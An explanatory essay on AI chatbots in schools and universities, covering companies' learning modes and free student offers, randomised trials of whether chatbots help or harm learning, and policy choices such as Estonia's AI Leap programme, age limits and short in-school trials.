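Suppose a 14-year-old has to multiply out (x + 3)(x − 5) for homework and writes x² − 15, forgetting the middle terms. She asks a chatbot, which gives her the right answer, x² − 2x − 15, and a clear explanation. She copies the answer without reading the explanation, gets full marks and makes the same mistake in a test on Friday. A different chatbot might have asked her how many products there are when each term in one bracket multiplies each term in the other. This would have taken her longer and might have annoyed her, but she might also have got the test question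 right. The first chatbot still looks better when judged by her homework marks or her thumbs-up rating.

She could equally have read the explanation and learned from it. Experiments could show whether students do so in practice, but companies had run very few when they began to compete for students.

### From bans to free subscriptions

OpenAI released ChatGPT in the middle of a school year, without a version for schools. Los Angeles blocked it on school networks in December 2022, and New York City did the same in January 2023 but dropped its ban in May. The bans could do little about homework, since pupils could open ChatGPT at home.

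On 2 April 2025, Anthropic launched Claude for Education, which included a Learning mode that responds to questions with further questions. The next day, OpenAI made ChatGPT Plus free to college students in the US and Canada until the end of May, which covered most final exams. Two weeks later, Google offered US students its paid plan for free until the spring 2026 exams.

OpenAI's offer may have been a reply to Anthropic's. A company can decide on a discount overnight because it takes far less preparation than a new model. But because of the exam calendar, companies would have approached students in April even if they had ignored one another, and no public document shows when OpenAI made its plans.

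Companies probably have more reason to rush to win students than most other customers. A student who learns to study with one chatbot may use it throughout a degree and then ask an employer for it, so the first-mover advantage could be large. Companies that offer free access before exams also reach students when they are most tempted to ask a chatbot for answers.

Whole institutions signed up too. In February 2025, California State University agreed to provide ChatGPT to more than 460,000 students. The school district of Miami-Dade has given Google's Gemini to more than 105,000 high-school students, according to Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026). (Accelerate is a non-profit that commissions studies of classroom tools.)

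OpenAI, Google and Anthropic expanded access to learning modes in their chatbots just before the next school year. OpenAI released study mode on 29 July 2025, Google released Guided Learning on 6 August, and Anthropic opened its mode to ordinary users later that month. Google had been adapting models for teaching since 2024, so OpenAI could have influenced when Guided Learning was released but is unlikely to be the reason it exists. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches Study Mode for ChatGPT*, consumer accounts got study mode immediately, while ChatGPT Edu, the version universities pay for, would get it in the following weeks.

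### What the companies knew about learning

OpenAI wrote the instructions behind study mode with teachers and learning specialists. But in *Introducing study mode*, the company acknowledged that research on the best ways to use AI in education was "still taking shape" and promised longer studies. It did not publish a trial showing that students learned more.

| Company | Learning mode | Evidence of learning published at launch | Evidence published later |
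|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Learning mode, April 2025 | No trial | Data on how students use Claude; an experiment with programmers |
| OpenAI | Study mode, July 2025 | No trial | A trial with more than 300 college students |
| Google | Guided Learning, August 2025 | Experts' ratings of AI tutors | A trial with 165 pupils and supervised AI |

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes*, published in March 2026, describes the company's trial of study mode with more than 300 students preparing for exams in microeconomics and neuroscience. Some could use study mode, while the rest used ordinary online resources such as Google and YouTube, with AI summaries turned off. Students with study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics. There was no clear difference in neuroscience, though technical problems had cut into some students' time. The sessions before each exam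 were nominally 40 minutes long, so the trial doesn't show how much students would remember a month later.

OpenAI concluded that exam scores miss things such as persistence and motivation, and it is developing its own measures with Stanford and the University of Tartu in Estonia. A commentator in Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* was suspicious of a company that needs a new measure to show that its product works. That suspicion is reasonable, but OpenAI is right that a single exam misses a lot. Its system can also include exam results and established tests of memory and critical thinking, which would make a fall in learning easier to detect even if the new measures showed improvement.

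OpenAI has also publicised a larger experiment, *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?*, in which Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues (2026) gave some of 1,053 first-year students at Bocconi University access to GPT-4o for a 45-minute business case. Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI. Access raised the average mark from about 2.1 by 0.86 points on a five-point scale. The students took no later test without ChatGPT, so the result shows that they handed in better work, but not whether they learned more. OpenAI's own *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) points out that polished answers are weaker evidence of what a student understands when AI can help produce them.

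The same experiment included brief training in causal reasoning, which led students to offer a wider variety of ideas but didn't raise their marks, which graders based on conventional marketing goals. A school that judges a chatbot by its effect on marks would miss this benefit of the training.

Google had tested its models with teaching experts, but *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (2026) reports that one evaluation of five AI systems measured only which ones expert tutors preferred. In November 2025, Google and Eedi, a British maths platform, published a trial of Google's LearnLM model with 165 pupils at five secondary schools. Pupils tutored by LearnLM solved 66.2% of problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for those with human tutors. But a human tutor approved or edited every message LearnLM drafted, so the trial provides little evidence of how a pupil would do using Guided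 Learning alone at home.

According to FutureEd, a think tank at Georgetown University, Anthropic reported that many college students seemed to use AI to get answers. In an experiment by Anthropic researchers, software developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on a test taken without AI. Neither study tested Learning mode, but Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing results that don't help to sell Claude.

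The companies can reasonably defend launching without trials. Students were already using ordinary chatbots, and OpenAI's team concedes that standard ChatGPT can act as an "answer machine", according to Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT’s Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026). A year of testing would have left students using standard ChatGPT for another year. This defence is stronger for study mode than for free subscriptions, which also gave students more access to the ordinary product.

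### Trials with GPT-4

Many of the trials report gains in standard deviations. A gain of 0.2 moves an average student to about the 58th percentile.

The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), which a leading journal published in 2025. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the study involved nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Some pupils practised maths with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, some used a guarded version that drew on teachers' advice to give hints instead of answers, and the rest had no chatbot.

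Pupils with the plain chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than pupils without one but scored 17% lower on a later test, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. Pupils with the guarded version solved 127% more practice problems than those without a chatbot, but did no better on the test.

A company that measured only performance during practice would have judged both chatbots successful. Guardrails prevented most of the harm but didn't produce a gain.

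Two other trials from the GPT-4 period were much more favourable. Kestin and colleagues (2025) had 194 Harvard physics students study one topic with an AI tutor at home and another in a class built around group problem-solving. The typical student learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. The researchers had given the tutor worked solutions and detailed instructions on how to teach each problem, so the result doesn't apply to a general chatbot.

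The World Bank's *From chalkboards to chatbots* describes a 2024 pilot in Nigeria in which pupils used Microsoft Copilot, guided by teachers, in after-school English classes for six weeks. Pupils gained about 0.3 standard deviations on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. But the comparison group had no extra classes, so the trial can't separate the chatbot's effect from that of the extra teaching, which would probably have helped on its own.

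### Trials published in 2026

A plain chatbot can also help students learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half could use AI and had a GPT-4o account open on their screens. Everyone then took a test without AI, and another a week later.

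Students with AI access scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test, or 0.28 standard deviations. A week later they were 3.9 points ahead, or 0.21 standard deviations, but this result is less certain because its 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to about 8 points. More students with AI access than without it broke the rules during the first test. Excluding those who admitted it reduces the first gain to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules on the second test.

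How students used the chatbot seemed to matter. In their conversation logs, 61% of those who used AI worked with it, mainly asking for explanations, and 9% had it do the work. Most of the others did both. Students who had AI write for them submitted better essays at first, but a week later the advantage was gone. But the students chose how to use AI, so those who delegated may have been less interested in learning to begin with.

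Students with AI access scored better than the others but didn't rate their own knowledge any higher. Students' own impressions are therefore a poor substitute for a test, even when AI does help them.

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain from personalizing the difficulty of practice problems, rather than from the chatbot itself. The study followed 770 students at ten Taipei high schools through a five-month programming course in 2025. Every student had the same chatbot, which avoided giving answers to anyone who hadn't made a serious attempt. For half of the students, an algorithm also chose the difficulty of each new problem, partly by judging their conversations with the chatbot. The others worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard.

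On a written exam without devices, students with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than students without it. Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students with some experience gained almost nothing. Students with the adaptive sequence solved about as many problems as the others but spent more time on them. Since every student had the chatbot, the trial couldn't test whether the chatbot itself helped.

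Chung and colleagues say that by some estimates a gain of 0.15 equals six to nine months of schooling. Such conversions are very rough. Accelerate equated a gain of 0.11 on a US maths test with about three months, and at that rate a gain of 0.15 would equal about four months.

That US figure comes from Goblins, a maths website on which an AI tutor talks pupils through problems their teachers have set. In *Same researcher, opposite results*, Barshay (2026) reports that a school district in Arizona introduced it to 6,000 pupils in 2025–26. Those who solved at least two problems a week did better on the state's year-end test than similar pupils who used it less, though they may have been keener on maths. Half the pupils used Goblins that much, an unusually high share for educational software. Jing Liu of the University of Maryland, who led the study, thinks they liked talking to a cartoon of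 their own teacher.

Liu also tested an AI assistant built by his university. In autumn 2025, he randomly chose 15 of 30 professors to add it to their courses, and those professors' students became less engaged and got lower grades. Because the assignment was random, this is better evidence of harm than the Arizona study is of benefit, though the sample was small. The university's provost had asked for the trial before offering the assistant to all 40,000 students.

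### Why the results differ

| Trial | AI used | Limits or supervision | Comparison | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, plain version | GPT-4 | None | Practice alone | 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, guarded version | GPT-4 | Hints written with teachers | Practice alone | No difference |
| Kestin and colleagues | GPT-4 | Prepared solutions and teaching steps | A class with group work | Gains more than doubled |
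| Nigeria | Copilot, based on GPT-4 | Teachers in the room | No extra classes | About 0.3 SD higher |
| Google and Eedi | LearnLM | A human approved each message | Human tutors | 5.5 points higher |
| Contractor and Reyes | Mostly GPT-4o | None | Study without AI | 0.21 SD higher after a week |
| Chung and colleagues | A guarded chatbot | Answers only after effort | The same chatbot | 0.15 SD higher |

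In studies of AI tutors, the comparison group matters as much as the chatbot, because it is harder to outperform a good class than no extra teaching. Students' tasks and incentives also differ, even among studies of plain chatbots. The Turkish pupils had problems with a single right answer, which a chatbot could simply give them. The Middlebury students had less reason to cut their work short because they were studying a subject they knew little about, could win money for high scores and couldn't leave for the first 50 minutes.

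Most of these trials were also too short to show what habits students develop over a year. AIgazine's *Study*, a news summary, reports a longer test of memory in which 120 undergraduates studied with or without ChatGPT. Those who had used it remembered less in a surprise test 45 days later. Very small trials that find no difference are weak evidence that AI has no effect. UMass Amherst reports that AI didn't change exam scores in an economics course, but the two classes had only 29 and 28 students. A comparison of that size would miss an effect smaller than about 0.5 standard deviations more often than not, and every gain the table gives in standard deviations is smaller than that.

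Guiding students' use of chatbots seems to help them learn. *Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) tested a study assistant in econometrics courses at a Chilean university, and J-PAL summarises the main finding as *Guiding College Students’ AI use Improves Learning*. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), a review from Stanford's SCALE initiative, found in the spring that tools with teaching guardrails looked more promising than general chatbots. But by November, after more trials, their advantage was less clear. *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don’t let the kids know* (Meltzer, 2026) reports that education-specific tools aren't necessarily better.

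Many meta-analyses of AI in education, which average the results of many trials, are unreliable. All 39 report substantial benefits. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports that Patrick O'Neill, a professor at Ivy Tech Community College in Indiana, audited 14 of them and found serious errors. One underlying study compared nursing students who had three hours a week with an instructor and AI with students who had no sessions at all. Some of the cited papers don't exist. O'Neill also found that two thirds of journals' calls for papers on AI in education invited research on its benefits.

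A journal retracted a meta-analysis almost a year after publishing it in May 2025. Chung and colleagues cite what seems to be the same paper as evidence that ChatGPT helps on average.

Contractor and Reyes compared their result with 14 other experimental studies and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.29. This is probably a better estimate than those in the 39 meta-analyses, but it combines plain chatbots with guarded ones and easy comparisons with hard ones, so a school can't assume that the chatbot it buys will produce the average gain.

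### Homework, exams and newer models

Grades from ordinary courses suggest that homework has become a worse guide to learning. Columbia University's *aiX Weekly* (2026), a digest that Claude compiles and a person reviews, describes a study that followed 26,811 students over time and a Berkeley analysis of 500,000 grades. Both found a gap between homework and exam results in courses exposed to AI.

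Such a gap doesn't prove that students are learning less. If homework marks rise from 75 to 90 while exam marks stay at 70, the gap grows from 5 points to 20 with no change in learning. But a teacher who relies on homework marks can't tell who needs help. Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, argues that grades carry less information when AI can do the work that earns them.

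All the trials used models that are now out of date. The Turkish pupils' chatbot got only about half of their maths problems right, and current models would rarely make such mistakes. More accurate explanations should help pupils who read them. But a more capable chatbot can also do more of a pupil's work, such as filling in an online quiz. Better models could increase both the benefit from explanations and the harm from handing over work, and the trials can't show which effect is larger.

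### Teachers

There is stronger evidence that AI helps teachers with their own work. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 60% of US public-school teachers said they had used AI that school year, and weekly users thought it saved them about six hours a week. Fesler and colleagues found trials in which teachers spent less time planning without producing worse lessons.

AI can also improve feedback when a person stays in charge. In a trial with 354 economics students, teaching assistants received AI suggestions for comments on essays and decided what to keep. University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* (2026) reports that students' revisions improved by the equivalent of moving from the 50th to the 70th percentile. The assistants rejected or corrected 12% of the AI's judgements. The trial measured revisions of the same essay, so it does not show whether students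 would write a better essay next time.

Saving teachers' time with AI can have drawbacks for pupils. A trial in Turkey with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils found that pupils became less motivated when their teachers used AI. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told FutureEd that he thinks teachers were using AI to replace their own materials and making very little effort to improve what it produced.

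AI companies pay for some of the training that might prevent this. In July 2025, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic put $23 million into an academy run with the American Federation of Teachers, which aims to train 400,000 teachers over five years. That is less than $60 a teacher, which makes it a cheap way for the companies to reach the people who choose classroom tools. The union can still run good courses. But teachers should also learn when not to use a chatbot, and the sponsors have little reason to emphasise that.

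### Adopt, wait or restrict

Estonia has adopted AI fastest. Its AI Leap programme gave nearly 20,000 pupils in the upper years of school free access to ChatGPT. The country's reasoning, as PCWPlus' *Ingyenes ChatGPT hozzáférést biztosít húszezer diáknak Észtország* describes it, is that pupils use chatbots anyway and a complete ban is unrealistic. To justify adoption, this needs two further premises:

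1. Pupils already use chatbots for schoolwork.
2. Schools can't stop them.
3. Pupils learn more from guided use than from unguided use.
4. Schools can provide the guidance.
5. Therefore, schools should adopt chatbots now.

The first premise is clearly true. About 92% of Latin American students in a 2026 survey that J-PAL cites used generative AI. The second is true of homework but false of exams and supervised lessons. The third has reasonable support. The OECD's digital education outlook (2026) similarly concluded that AI can support learning when clear teaching principles guide it, but that outsourcing tasks to it improves performance without real learning.

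The fourth is the weakest. *Tehisaru* (2026), an article in Estonia's teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht, draws on 33 interviews with pupils and teachers at five of the schools. It describes a wide gap between the schools, with people at some unable even to create an account. A pupil who gets a guided chatbot at school can also keep using a plain one at home. The argument is therefore a stronger case for teaching pupils how to use AI than for buying them all a subscription.

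Estonia is at least studying its own programme. OpenAI's new measures are being tried there over several months, and the University of Tartu's ethics centre has published an independent analysis of twelve risks. Õpetajate Leht's *Tartu ülikooli eetikakeskuse töörühma analüüs toob esile tehisaru peamised riskid hariduses* (2026) reports the analysis's main conclusion, that AI can strengthen education only if educational aims determine how schools use it.

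Others argue that schools should wait for good evidence that a product helps before giving it to every child. They say that such evidence doesn't yet exist and that waiting does little harm. The evidence is thin. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 studies that could show cause and effect, up from 20 in the spring, but only five of the new studies of tools for pupils took place in US schools. Schools have also begun to use chatbots for purposes with even less evidence. At one school in Ohio, pupils practise social skills by talking to a gloomy chatbot called Jordan, and one pupil told NPR that he had "built a little relationship" with it (*Welcome to the 'Wild West' of AI in schools*, 2026).

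The claim that waiting does little harm is more doubtful, because pupils will use chatbots before their schools adopt them. Evidence is also always about an earlier version of the product, so a school that insists on a trial of the current one will never adopt anything. Maryland's approach seems better than either waiting or adopting chatbots everywhere at once, since the university ran a trial with some classes before deciding about the rest.

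A third policy depends on age. Young children know less, so they are worse at spotting wrong answers, and they are still learning to read, write and calculate, which a chatbot can do for them. *Harvard Taps 5,000 Studies to Show How AI Helps or Hinders Learning* (Langreo, 2026) reports that AI's effects can differ with a child's age and the skills the child is developing. But most of the good trials involved teenagers or adults, so there is little direct evidence for any particular age limit. The Turkish pupils relied on the plain chatbot even though they were in high school.

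Governments have mostly chosen restrictions of this kind. UNESCO suggested a minimum age of 13 in 2023. In 2025, China's education ministry told schools that primary pupils shouldn't use open-ended AI tools on their own. New York City and Los Angeles moved to restrict generative AI in classrooms around September 2026, according to Accelerate. Estonia, by contrast, is extending its programme to vocational schools. Ivo Visak, who runs it, acknowledged in Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026) that younger pupils already use AI on a massive scale.

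The EU's AI Act treats AI used to decide admissions, mark students or detect cheating as high-risk, and it bans most emotion recognition in schools. These rules generally do not cover a chatbot that helps a pupil with an equation. Neither the EU nor China requires a company to show that pupils learn from its product.

### When the product changes every few weeks

OpenAI launched new models on four days between 3 September and 17 November 2026, all within the first term of the school year. Research takes much longer. The Middlebury experiment took place in spring 2025, and the latest version of the paper is from October 2026. If a teacher plans a lesson around something chatbots can't do, a new model may be able to do it within a few weeks.

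Schools can keep their tests stable even if the chatbots change. A short test without AI after each topic shows whether pupils have learned it, whichever model they used. Teachers can also set more of the graded work in class, where they can see how pupils do it.

Quick trials are also possible. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes randomised trials that British teachers ran themselves with Medly, an AI tutor for science exams. A trial needs about 390 pupils in each group, more than most schools can spare, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.2 standard deviations. Each pupil could instead use the chatbot for one topic and work without it for another, with the topics swapped for half the pupils. About 120 pupils in all would then be enough if their scores on the two topics were fairly closely related (a correlation of 0.7). Such a trial would miss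 slow changes in study habits, but a school could finish it in half a term.

Schools and universities could also require a company to keep the same model until the end of term, give notice before changing it, and let teachers lock the learning mode. OpenAI launched study mode as a setting that students could switch off at any time. The guarded chatbot in the Turkish trial had no such switch, so a pupil who can leave study mode has something closer to the trial's plain version. A single school has little power to demand these terms, but California State University, with its 460,000 students, might get them.
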